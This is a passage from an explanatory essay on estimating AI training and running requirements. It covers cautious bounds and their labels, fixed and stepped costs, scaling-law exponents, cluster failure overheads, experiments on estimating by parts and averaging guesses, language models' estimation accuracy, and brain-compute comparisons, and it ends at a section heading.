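With some distributions, multiplying cautious inputs doesn't produce a cautious estimate. Suppose each of five independent inputs has a 9% chance of being close to zero and otherwise lies near its central value. Each input's 10th percentile is then also near its central value. The true product falls far below the supposed bound whenever at least one input is close to zero, which happens 38% of the time. An estimator who multiplies low percentiles should therefore simulate the product before attaching a probability to it. Cullen did this for five published analyses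 and found that caution compounded dramatically in some and much less in others.

### Deliberate bounds

Sometimes a bound is more useful than a central estimate because it can settle an argument. Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann, who analysed military systems at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, advised analysts to grant their opponents' assumptions and check whether their own recommendation was still better. If it is, nobody needs to agree on the disputed numbers. Kahn and Mann called this an *a fortiori* argument. Isegoria's *An ingenious analyst can often discover exciting and brilliant but “obvious” things* (2017) reprints their advice.

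Suppose a site for an AI data centre has a power line that can carry 40 megawatts, and the owner accepts that the planned training run needs at least 77,000 H100s at full load. At 700 watts each, the chips alone draw 54 megawatts, and the rest of the servers and the cooling add to that. The site needs a bigger line whether the company uses 77,000 chips or 290,000.

If the existing line can carry 100 megawatts, the bound is no longer enough to decide. In such cases, Kahn and Mann advise working out the break-even value, at which both options are equally good, and asking people whether they expect the actual value to be above or below it. Here, 143,000 chips alone would use the line's full capacity. People who disagree about the exact number of chips may still agree that it will be higher than 143,000.

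The EPA uses upper bounds to decide what to study. If a risk is too small to worry about even under cautious assumptions, the agency can drop it and focus on others. Some members of the National Academies committee that reviewed the agency's methods went further and wanted its standard assumptions to be both scientifically plausible and cautious, to protect public health when the science is uncertain.

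Even Nichols and Zeckhauser, who oppose the practice, describe a case in which comparing bounds supported the right decision. In 1985 the EPA decided to allow less lead in petrol, and critics warned that this might increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The lead estimate was a partial count, because its figure for heart disease and strokes covered only white men aged 40 to 59. The benzene estimate was an upper bound, which assumed that risk stays proportional to exposure down to levels more than a thousand times lower than those studied. Both choices favoured the critics, but lead still appeared far more dangerous, with possibly 5,000 deaths a year against fewer than four cancer cases from benzene emissions at service stations. If the benzene figure had been 10,000, the comparison would not have shown which was more dangerous, because the difference could have come entirely from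 how the two estimates were made.

The main weakness of bounds is that they depend on a wide margin. "At least 77,000 chips" is compatible with both 80,000 and 3 million, so it is little help to someone deciding how many to order. Nichols and Zeckhauser complain that senior EPA officials usually received only the upper bound on a risk, and would give them the expected value instead. If a risk has a 90% chance of being 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of being 1 in 10,000, its expected value is about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the upper figure. For AI requirements, it is safer to give the median and a range alongside the bound, because a few extreme possibilities can dominate the mean.

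Another problem is that the cautious direction depends on the decision. An electricity company that fears blackouts should plan for high demand from data centres, while a lender who fears the data centres will stand empty should assume low demand. A developer checking that it is below a legal compute threshold needs an upper bound on its training compute, while a regulator trying to prove that the developer is above it needs a lower bound. Someone preparing for dangerous AI might cautiously assume that it needs little computation and could come soon, while someone wary of predicting dramatic change might cautiously assume that it needs a lot and is further off. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) similarly argues that strong rules of precaution forbid every option, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk.

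### What a label should state

"Conservative" is a poor label for an estimate because it can mean either high or low. Epoch AI's energy estimate for a chatbot request is conservative because its assumptions are deliberately high, while a conservative estimate of a company's chip purchases would usually be low. A label should give the direction in plain words, such as "probably too low" or "at least".

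The label should also state how confident the author is. "Certain, given these inputs" is different from "95% likely", and an author who has multiplied several cautious inputs without checking the result should say that the probability is unknown. The label should list what the figure leaves out and, if possible, how large the omissions are, because a partial count that misses 5% of the total is nearly a central estimate, while one that misses 90% is useful mainly for ruling out low values.

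Denain and Wu label one of their figures well. They estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on R&D computing, or about 12% without the company's video models. In a note, they say that the 12% is a lower bound because they removed the video models from the training costs but left research on those models in the total. They give both the direction of the error and the reason for it, but 12% still isn't a firm minimum, because the training costs are estimates too, and the 90% range for the share runs from 6.4% to 23.5%.

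For the chip example, a full label might read: "At least 77,000 chips for a run of 5e26 FLOP or more, completed within 150 days on chips with a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s or less. Likely but not certain, since utilisation could exceed 50%. Excludes chips for experiments and for serving users." If a company publishes nothing, we don't know how many chips the label excludes. As a rough guide, OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other R&D computing in 2024 for every dollar it spent on final training runs.

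## Theory: proportional scaling and fixed costs

The worked example estimated power and cost by multiplying Colossus's figures per chip by 290,000. This shortcut assumes that power and cost grow in proportion to the number of chips. Many costs don't, often because part of the cost is fixed, meaning that it stays the same however much anyone makes or uses. The simplest model adds the fixed cost F to the marginal cost v (the cost of one more unit) times the quantity q:

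total cost = F + v × q

Suppose the fixed cost F is 100 and the marginal cost v is 1. Ten units cost 110, or 11 each. Multiplying this average by 10,000 gives an estimate of 110,000 for 10,000 units, which is about eleven times the true cost of 10,100. Someone who estimates the cost of ten units from the marginal cost alone gets 10, which is one eleventh of the true cost.

Both people have failed to treat the fixed cost separately, but their errors go in opposite directions. Scaling up the average cost of a small quantity counts the fixed cost many times over. Scaling down the average cost of a large quantity, or using the marginal cost alone, leaves most or all of it out. In general:

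estimate ÷ true cost = average cost at the starting quantity ÷ average cost at the target quantity

When scaling up, a proportional estimate is too high by at most the ratio of total cost to variable cost at the starting point, which is 110/10 = 11 here. If fixed costs make up only 20% of the starting total, the estimate is at most 1.25 times too high. When scaling down, the estimate can be too low by any factor, because the average cost keeps rising as the quantity shrinks.

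For an AI model, the computation for training is a fixed cost and the computation for each answer is a marginal cost. If training takes 1e27 FLOP and each answer takes 2e14, the total after a trillion answers is 1.2e27 FLOP, or an average of 1.2e15 per answer. Multiplying that average by 100 trillion answers gives 1.2e29 FLOP, nearly six times the true total of 2.1e28. Counting only the marginal cost gives 2e28, about 5% too low. For the first trillion answers, however, counting only the marginal cost gives a sixth of the true total.

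### A fixed part in the data a model needs

Cotra's biological anchors forecast multiplies the amount of training data by an "effective horizon length", roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model helped. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, the horizon length ranges from one to a billion "subjective seconds". A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. The horizon length is one of the largest uncertainties in the forecast.

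*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) tested how the need for data grows with the horizon in a simple case. A model learned to recognise handwritten digits by trial and error, and the researchers varied how many steps of later rewards counted towards each answer. A longer horizon makes the training signal noisier because it includes more rewards that the answer did not affect. The variance of the signal has one part that comes from the task and another that is proportional to h + 1/h − 2, where h is the horizon. The second part is zero when h is 1 and grows almost in proportion to h when h is large. Since twice the data can offset twice the variance, the data needed is roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

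The number of attempts the model needed to reach 99% accuracy fitted this closely, though less well for short horizons and larger models. Measuring the need at a short horizon and scaling it up in proportion will therefore overestimate the need at a long one. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a discussion of the paper, notes that the experiment ignores how rare rewards can be, which could raise the need. On the other hand, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that a model can do most of its learning on short tasks and only a little on long ones. Running a company has feedback loops up to eight orders of magnitude longer than balancing a pole, but multiplying the training data by that factor would probably overstate what a model needs.

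### Wrong exponents

Other costs grow as a power of size:

cost = constant × size^p

If a forecaster gets p wrong, the estimate is off by a factor equal to the scale ratio raised to the size of the error in p. Suppose training data should grow in proportion to a model's parameters (p = 1), but the forecaster uses p = 0.8. For a thousandfold increase in parameters, the forecaster expects about 250 times as much data instead of 1,000 times, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000^0.2, or about 4. The computation estimate is too low by the same factor, because computation is proportional to parameters times data.

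Cotra's forecast used an exponent of 0.8. The evidence at the time came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found that data should grow as parameters to the power 0.74 to avoid overfitting, where a model learns its training data too closely. For a different goal, getting the best model from a given amount of computation, the paper recommended spending most of any increase in computation on a larger model. Its rule implies an exponent of only 0.37, or 13 times as much data for 1,000 times the parameters.

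In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that data and parameters should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that used about the same computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' earlier result partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, regardless of length, which made training on less data look worse than it is. Later studies also traced the disagreement to which parameters each team counted.

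Even the 2022 paper doesn't give a single exponent. Its three methods imply about 1.0, 1.04 and 1.17. Over a thousandfold increase in parameters, the highest exponent implies 3.3 times as much data as the lowest.

Several recent papers support an exponent of 1 but give different constants. The 2022 paper led to a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that 10 to 12 tokens per parameter was best, with no significant trend as computation increased. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) also found a nearly constant ratio, but of bytes to parameters, because the amount of text per token can vary between models.

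The constant is hard to pin down because small errors in the fit have large effects. The usual formula for a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, is:

loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / data^β

The best amount of data then grows as the number of parameters to the power α/β. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of data to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that with α near 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A. A 10% error in B/A would change the ratio by about 30%. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also derives a constant ratio. Its exponent is 1/3, so the ratio is about as sensitive to errors in B/A.

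*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest recent challenge to a constant ratio. It raises the sum of the two fractions to a further power, so that the benefit of more data depends on model size. The formula implies that data should grow as parameters to the power of about 0.8 when fitted to an existing set of 404 training runs, and about 1.2 when fitted to the paper's own set of 134. Over a thousandfold increase in parameters, the increases in data implied by these two exponents differ by a factor of more than 10.

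Their formula usually predicts loss better than the 2022 one. But on the largest models in the first set, the average errors were nearly the same, 2.3% and 2.5%, even though the two formulas recommend very different ratios at larger scales. So a formula can predict loss well without reliably estimating how much data to use. An exponent of 1 is still a sensible central estimate, but over a thousandfold increase in parameters, a range of 0.8 to 1.2 makes the data requirement uncertain by a factor of 4 in either direction. A thousandfold is roughly the increase in parameters from runs of 1e21 FLOP, typical of these experiments, to the largest runs of 2026.

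Developers also do not have to choose the ratio that makes training most efficient. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Qwen3-8B was trained on 4,500 tokens per parameter, so an estimate of its training computation based on its size and the rule of 20 would have been too low by a factor of 225.

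### Costs that come in steps

Some costs stay flat for a while and then jump:

cost = price of one step × (quantity ÷ step size, rounded up)

AI servers often hold eight chips each, as in the two Meta research clusters studied in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024). A company that needs nine chips must therefore buy sixteen. Rounding up adds at most seven chips, which hardly matters to a company that needs 290,000.

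Large steps can matter at any scale. Suppose an electricity company sells power connections in blocks of 100 megawatts. The two earlier power estimates for the 290,000-chip machine were just under 400 megawatts, which requires four blocks, and 435 megawatts, which requires five. A 9% difference in power becomes a 25% difference in the number of blocks. The marginal cost is misleading here too, since an extra chip adds no connection cost until it pushes the total past a multiple of 100 megawatts.

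Communication delays also increase in steps. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network in which the delay between chips in different racks is 7 times the delay within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones of the data centre and 30 times between buildings.

### Overheads that grow with the number of chips

The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and the time this takes tends to grow with the number of chips. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) increased the number of H100 chips from 128 to 2,048 while giving each chip the same amount of work. Each chip processed 37% less per second but used only 6% less power. Sixteen times as many chips therefore did about ten times as much work per second,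 and each token took about 50% more energy.

Splitting a fixed amount of work among more chips was even less efficient. Going from 16 chips to 256 reduced utilisation from 40% to less than 15%, so sixteen times as many chips were less than six times as fast. Extending these declines to 290,000 chips would be a mistake, because engineers can divide the work differently. Fernandez and colleagues also found arrangements that reduced the time lost to communication.

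Failures are another overhead. If one broken part stops the whole run and parts fail independently, then:

time between failures = average lifetime of a part ÷ number of parts

*MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for network links that last five years on average. In a cluster of 100,000 chips with one link each, the formula gives a failure every 26 minutes. Kokolis and colleagues found that the rule described Meta's clusters well for jobs of more than 32 chips. From the failure rate of the larger jobs, they projected one failure every 1.8 hours with 16,384 chips and one every 14 minutes with 131,072. However, the projection depends on which job size it starts from. They also report 7.9 hours between failures for jobs with 1,024 chips, which would scale proportionally to less than 4 minutes for 131,072.

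The share of time lost is the time lost per failure divided by the time between failures. Restarting takes longer on a larger machine, so this share can grow faster than the number of chips. At Meta, setting up the connections between chips took twelve times as long with six times as many chips, rising from 17 seconds with 16,000 chips to about 200 seconds with 98,000. A job on about 32,000 chips spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. For 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues calculated a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. On these figures, three times as many chips would do about 1.4 times as much training.

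The 44% may be too pessimistic. The 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day. At that rate, with eight chips per server, a 100,000-chip job would be interrupted every 50 minutes, leaving 80% of the time for training. The overhead would still be several times larger than on 32,000 chips. Meta's engineers also changed the system so that most of the machine keeps training while the failed part restarts. This cut the time lost per failure to 3 minutes, which raised useful training time from 44% to 80% at one failure every 18 minutes. An overhead measured on one system design is therefore a poor basis for predicting the overhead of the next.

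### Growth rates

Small errors in a growth rate compound in the same way as errors in an exponent:

error after n years = (assumed yearly growth ÷ true yearly growth)^n

Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 1.8. Their projection of two million chips for 2030 uses the central rate. Five years of growth from Colossus would give 1.5 million chips at the low rate and 3.8 million at the high rate. After ten years, the high figure would be six times the low one. The interval covers only uncertainty in measuring the past trend, and allowing for a change in the trend would widen the range. In her forecast, Cotra misjudged the growth of effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the gain from better training methods.

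Expanding computing capacity quickly can itself raise costs. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, includes "adjustment costs" for expanding capacity. An estimate of the cost of a sudden expansion may therefore be too low if it uses today's price per chip.

### Checking an estimate at two scales

A simple way to catch these errors is to estimate the resources required at two quantities and compare the ratios. If ten times the quantity requires ten times the resources, proportional scaling is reasonable over that range. A smaller increase suggests a fixed cost, while a larger one suggests an overhead that grows with scale, such as the extra computation per token for long inputs.

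Accountants use costs at two levels of activity to separate fixed from variable costs. Lumen Learning's *High-Low Method* gives the example of a dog groomer whose costs were $740 in a month with 500 dogs and $980 in a month with 800. The extra 300 dogs cost $240, or $0.80 each. At that rate, 800 dogs account for $640 of the $980, which leaves a fixed cost of $340. Scaling up the cheaper month in proportion would have given $1,184 for 800 dogs, which is 21% too high. O'Reilly's *High-low Method* advises choosing the months with the highest and lowest activity, rather than the highest and lowest cost.

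Two points aren't enough to show which formula is right. A power law with an exponent of 0.6 fits the groomer's two months just as well. But for 8,000 dogs it predicts a cost of about $3,900, while the fixed-plus-marginal model predicts $6,740. A third estimate at a very different scale would help, and so would asking what the groomer would still pay in a month with no dogs. The power law predicts a cost of zero for that month, which is wrong if the groomer pays rent.

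If nobody used a chatbot next month, the company running it would save most of the electricity for answering requests. But it would already have paid for the training run and the research behind it, and it would still be paying for idle machines.

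## Experiments: how well people and language models estimate by parts

Breaking a quantity into parts improves an estimate only if the estimator knows the parts better than the whole. Suppose someone multiplies four independent parts, each uncertain by a factor of 3. The product is uncertain by a factor of 9, which is better than a direct guess uncertain by a factor of 100 but much worse than one uncertain by a factor of 2. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether estimating by parts helps, using questions whose answers they could look up.

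### Parts or a direct guess

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly divided 151 students into two groups. One group guessed five quantities directly. The other group estimated the parts of each quantity, and the researchers had chosen those parts before they knew the answers. For example, the parts for the number of packs of Polaroid colour film used in the United States in 1970 included the population, the size of a family, the share of families with a camera and the number of packs each Polaroid owner used. The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so an error of 5 means the estimate was either five times the true value or one fifth of it.

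In 13 comparisons across three sets of classes, estimates from parts had the smaller median error in 11 and tied in one. They helped most on the questions that students knew least about. For the number of American families, the median error was about 1.3 with either method. For the weight of tobacco produced in a year, 64% of direct guesses were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of estimates from parts. But the size of the gain varied, with the median error for tobacco falling from 103 to 2.1 in one set of classes and only from 9.0 to 5.7 in another.

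MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that estimating by parts helps mainly with very large, unfamiliar numbers. To illustrate how poorly people judge such numbers, they described an error involving one of the 1975 questions, which asked how many postcards Philadelphia students had sent to a radio contest. The answer was 66.5 million, but the published paper gave it as 66.5 billion, more than 13,000 cards for every resident of the metropolitan area. Other papers repeated the figure, and nobody questioned it.

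Their own experiment collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people. The errors below are geometric means:

| Quantity (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Error of direct guesses | Error of estimates from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat grown in the world per year, bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Men's trousers made per year, pairs | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
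| Athletic shoes made per year, pairs | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Area of the country, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

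Estimating by parts improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities, but only the gains for wheat, accidents and area were statistically significant. MacGregor and Armstrong call the median gain for the large quantities "approximately a 20-fold improvement", but they got it by subtracting one error from the other. Dividing the errors gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

Estimating by parts made three of the four estimates of small quantities worse. It went wrong on the Argentine question because people disagreed about each part as much as about the answer, so multiplying the parts compounded their errors. One part was the population of the United States, which the median guess missed by a factor of almost 2. The participants could not look that number up, as a real forecaster would.

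Based on this evidence, the computation in a training run is a good candidate for estimating by parts. Hardly anyone has an intuition for 1e27 FLOP, and some of the inputs, such as a chip's peak speed, are in published specifications. But how many chips a secretive company used, and for how long, may be nearly as hard to guess as the total. Forecasters also have to choose the parts themselves. In an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 students who chose their own parts did worse than 11 who were given them, though the groups were too small to rule out chance.

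Estimating by parts did little to reduce overconfidence. In the 1994 experiment, people who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. People who estimated by parts expected 33% of their answers to be that close, but 9% were.

### Guessing twice

Someone working alone can also estimate the same quantity twice and average the results. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated this with 471 students in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014). The mean squared error was 589 for the first guess, 615 for the second and 541 for the average of the two. Averaging reduced the squared error by 8% compared with the first guess, about as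 much as in the original experiment.

These figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the errors of the two guesses, if any consistent bias counts as part of the error. Two guesses from one person were therefore worth about 1.1 independent guesses, according to the effective-number formula.

Waiting might make the second guess more independent of the first. In the original experiment, a three-week gap roughly doubled the gain over the first guess, but in the replication that gain was almost the same with or without the gap. Steegen and colleagues call the evidence on delay mixed, because the gap did increase the gain over the second guess.

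Another method is to have people question their own first estimate. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. Half then guessed again. The other half had to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and give a new answer based on those reasons. Averaging a student's two guesses improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points for those who just guessed again and by 4.1 points for those who reconsidered. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's would have improved it by 7.1 points.

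Averaging two guesses is more accurate than picking one at random only when the true value lies between them. The true value lay between the two guesses 8% of the time when students guessed again, 14% when they reconsidered, and 18% when the second guess came from someone else.

The benefit of reconsidering is less certain than these numbers suggest. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, noticed that students who simply guessed again gave the same date 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those who reconsidered. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the gain for each question and taken each student's median, which was zero for more than half of the students who simply guessed again. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. On this measure, the error fell by 5.1 years in both groups,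 from about 131 years.

In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig conceded that the advantage depends on the measure. They still preferred their own measure, because people's reluctance to change an answer is part of what the technique is meant to overcome. By either measure, the gains are small compared with the errors in most AI forecasts. In a reader survey reported in *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, people's first estimates of a distance were off by 918 kilometres on average, and averaging them with a second estimate reduced the error by less than 1%.

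### Seeing other people's answers

Other people's estimates are the better source of independent errors, as long as people make them without influencing one another. In a 2011 experiment, 144 people answered factual questions and could revise their answers after seeing the group's average or everyone's individual answers. Even this mild influence could undermine the benefit of averaging, because the answers moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a set.

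Later results are less uniform. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* drew on more than 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 people and found that social influence led to herding only in some cases. In an experiment described in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed a proportion, saw the others' guesses and tried again. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8.

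Individuals' estimates can improve without any improvement in the group's average. A person who moves towards that average gets much of the benefit of averaging, but anyone who planned to average the answers would have had that benefit anyway. A forecaster who wants several estimates of a company's chip purchases, for example, should therefore collect them before the estimators talk to one another.

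Experimental evidence also supports averaging such estimates on the log scale. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, people's initial answers were consistent with a lognormal distribution for 84% of 32 questions.

### Thirty answers from one language model

A language model can produce thirty estimates in the time a person needs for one. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested how much making many estimates helps, using 2.51 million answers that 15 models gave to 529 estimation questions. The models were publicly downloadable and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The median answer was off by a factor of about 70. The best model came within a factor of 3 of the truth on 34% of the questions, and the worst did so on 12%.

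They measured each error in orders of magnitude and divided it as follows:

error of one answer = model's overall bias + model's extra error on this question + remainder

The overall bias is the model's average error across all questions. The extra error is the same for every answer the model gives to a particular question. The remainder varies from one answer to the next, and averaging reduces only this part. If a model's answers to a question centre on 1e6 and the true value is 1e8, the average of a thousand answers will be very close to 1e6, which is still about 100 times too low.

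The question-specific error made up a median of 90.6% of the variance, so averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, and by at most 5.4%, compared with a single answer. To estimate how much averaging could have helped, Fortuna and Bertalanič kept the size of each error but randomized its sign, so that a model was no longer consistently too high or too low on any question. Averaging thirty answers would then have cut the error by 74–79%.

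The thirty answers did not influence one another. After the researchers subtracted the average error for the question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. Repeated answers can therefore be independent draws from one model and still share nearly all of their error. Similarly, a forecaster who runs a spreadsheet thousands of times with random inputs learns what the assumptions imply, but the extra runs cannot correct a missing factor or a badly centred range.

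Averaging works better when the shared part of the variance is small. On a separate set of 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, the shared part was only 19% for the model gpt-oss-20b, and averaging thirty answers cut its error by 22%.

Some of the shared error may come from mistakes in the answer key. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of the 529 questions because the models agreed with one another and disagreed strongly with the official answer. In the four cases they could check independently, the models were right. Removing all 29 questions reduced the models' typical shared error by only 5%.

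All 15 models also gave estimates that were too close to the middle of the scale. They overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion, with the typical crossover at about 2 million. For a true value of 10 billion, the median values across the models imply an estimate about 20 times too low. This trend explains a median of 17% of the question-specific variance. The quantities ranged from 1e-15 to 1e15, so the trend does not show how far off a model would be on a training run of 1e27 FLOP.

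### Debate and mixtures of models

Discussion made the models' answers agree more closely but did little to make them more accurate. In teams of five copies of one model, each copy saw the others' answers and revised its own twice. The typical spread within a team fell by 93%, from a factor of about 1.6 to a factor of 1.03, while the error on each question stayed the same. Averaging and debate together gave an error 2.1% lower than that of a single answer, but used fifteen times the computation. Models that revised their answers without seeing any others did at least as well. A software fault showed some copies a wrong version of another copy's answer, but leaving out the affected teams did not change these results.

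Different models make more independent errors than copies of one model do, but they still tend to err in the same direction on the same questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of two to five models. Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams made up of copies of a single one of them. When the researchers combined answers by geometric mean, no mixture was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. When they used the median instead, one mixture was significantly better.

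They could identify the most accurate model because they had the answers. A forecaster asking about a system that nobody has built may not know which model to trust. A mixture is then a reasonable choice, because nearly all of the mixtures did better than the average of their members' own teams.

### Asking a model for parts

Fortuna and Bertalanič also varied the instructions. One set of five prompts told models to:

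- multiply a chain of parts;
- start from a familiar quantity of the same kind and adjust it;
- set a lower and an upper limit and take their geometric mean;
- work backwards from the units of the answer;
- label every input as known, bounded or unusable.

The researchers gave each model in a team of five a different prompt and scored only the team as a whole, so the results do not show which prompt worked best. The teams' error fell by 4.6%, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

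Six models answered the same questions with the prompt for a chain of parts and with a plainer one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The prompt for parts lowered the average error from 2.53 to 2.34 orders of magnitude. The improvement may not come from the parts, however, since that prompt also warned about units and lost factors of ten. Both prompts also required the final number before the reasoning, and the models' thinking modes were off, so the models had to commit to an answer before writing out any parts.

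In another version, models had to list the parts first, and a calculator multiplied them. This made the average error 0.54 orders of magnitude larger and raised the share of answers that were wrong by more than a factor of 100 from 52% to 67%. Adding a list of facts, such as the world's population and the density of water, made the answers even worse. The models' main problem was evidently choosing the parts, not the arithmetic. As with the Argentine immigrants, multiplying several bad guesses can give an answer further from the truth than a single bad guess.

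These models are small by 2026 standards. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test the leading commercial systems, long reasoning before an answer, or searches for the specific facts a question needs. Any of these could reduce the error that a model repeats on a question, so the 1.7% is a poor guide to what a stronger system would gain. Any model's error can still be divided this way, but nobody can calculate the shared part of a forecast's error until the true value is known.

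### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecaster could tolerate a large error in a model's estimate if the model also gave a range that contained the answer as often as stated. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein and colleagues asked models estimation questions and requested ranges that should contain the answer with a given probability. The ranges contained it less often than they should have. When the researchers asked for greater confidence, the share of ranges that contained the answer often levelled off well below the target. The lower ends of such ranges are also poor lower bounds, because the true value will fall below them more often than the stated probability implies.

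Newer and larger models have a related problem on other kinds of tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 popular models, including commercial ones, on various reasoning tasks. The models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Models that reason before answering gave more nuanced confidence estimates.

Epstein and colleagues could correct the ranges by measuring how far they missed on questions with known answers and widening the ranges for new questions accordingly. This works if the new questions resemble the old ones. For the computation or electricity that a future AI system will need, the closest equivalent to questions with known answers is a record of earlier forecasts and how far they missed.

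## Comparison with the brain: computation to run a human-level system

The human brain is the only system known to perform every cognitive task that people can, so it is a natural reference point for estimating how much computation an AI system would need to do the same. The estimates below are for running a finished system, so they are given in FLOP/s. Training takes far more computation, which some forecasters have also estimated from the brain.

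Like any working example, the brain can show that some amount of computation is enough, but not that a system needs that much. The brain also doesn't perform FLOP, so its computation is hard to express in those terms. In a summary of its research, Open Philanthropy compares this to working out how many bricks a bridge would take by studying an old steel bridge.

The full study is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). It grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, who then advised the study's funder and now heads Anthropic. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating the answer. Cotra used the study in her biological anchors forecast.

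### Counting signals across synapses

The first method estimates the cost of a computer model that reproduces the brain's signalling. Brain cells called neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, or spikes, through connections called synapses. The brain has about 1e11 neurons and between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks that an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second. Each spike travels to all of the neuron's outgoing synapses, so:

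signals per second = synapses × firing rate = 1e13 to 1e15

The simplest model uses one FLOP per signal to add the signal's effect to the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per signal in case the effect is more complicated, which gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. A very simple rule that takes one operation per neuron every 10 milliseconds requires 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per neuron every tenth of a millisecond, or about 1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Learning, which changes the strength of synapses, adds anywhere from less than 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the brain's other ways of signalling, such as chemicals that spread between cells, add little, because they are slower, less precise, rarer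 or less clearly relevant to the brain's tasks.

The similar ranges for these three parts do not independently confirm one another, because Carlsmith explains that he started with one FLOP per signal and then checked what 10 or 100 times as much would cover. He also lists nine older estimates, published between 1989 and 2017, that multiply the number of synapses by their firing rate and get between 1e12 and 1e17 operations per second. These differ mainly in the values they use for those two inputs, so if the approach is wrong, all nine are wrong, and together they provide little more evidence than a single estimate would.

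The true figure could be well outside the range. In 2020, researchers trained an artificial neural network to reproduce a detailed simulation of a single neuron, and the network needed about 1e7 FLOP per millisecond. At that rate, the whole brain would take 1e21 FLOP/s. The true figure could also be lower, because groups of neurons seem to do a lot of redundant work. In local networks of thousands of neurons, the activity may vary along only about ten dimensions.

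Carlsmith also tries the method on a computer chip, where the answer is known. Nvidia's V100 has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks 1e9 times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that imitating it takes 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Overall, he finds the arguments for a number below his range more convincing than the arguments for one above it.

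### Scaling up from part of the brain

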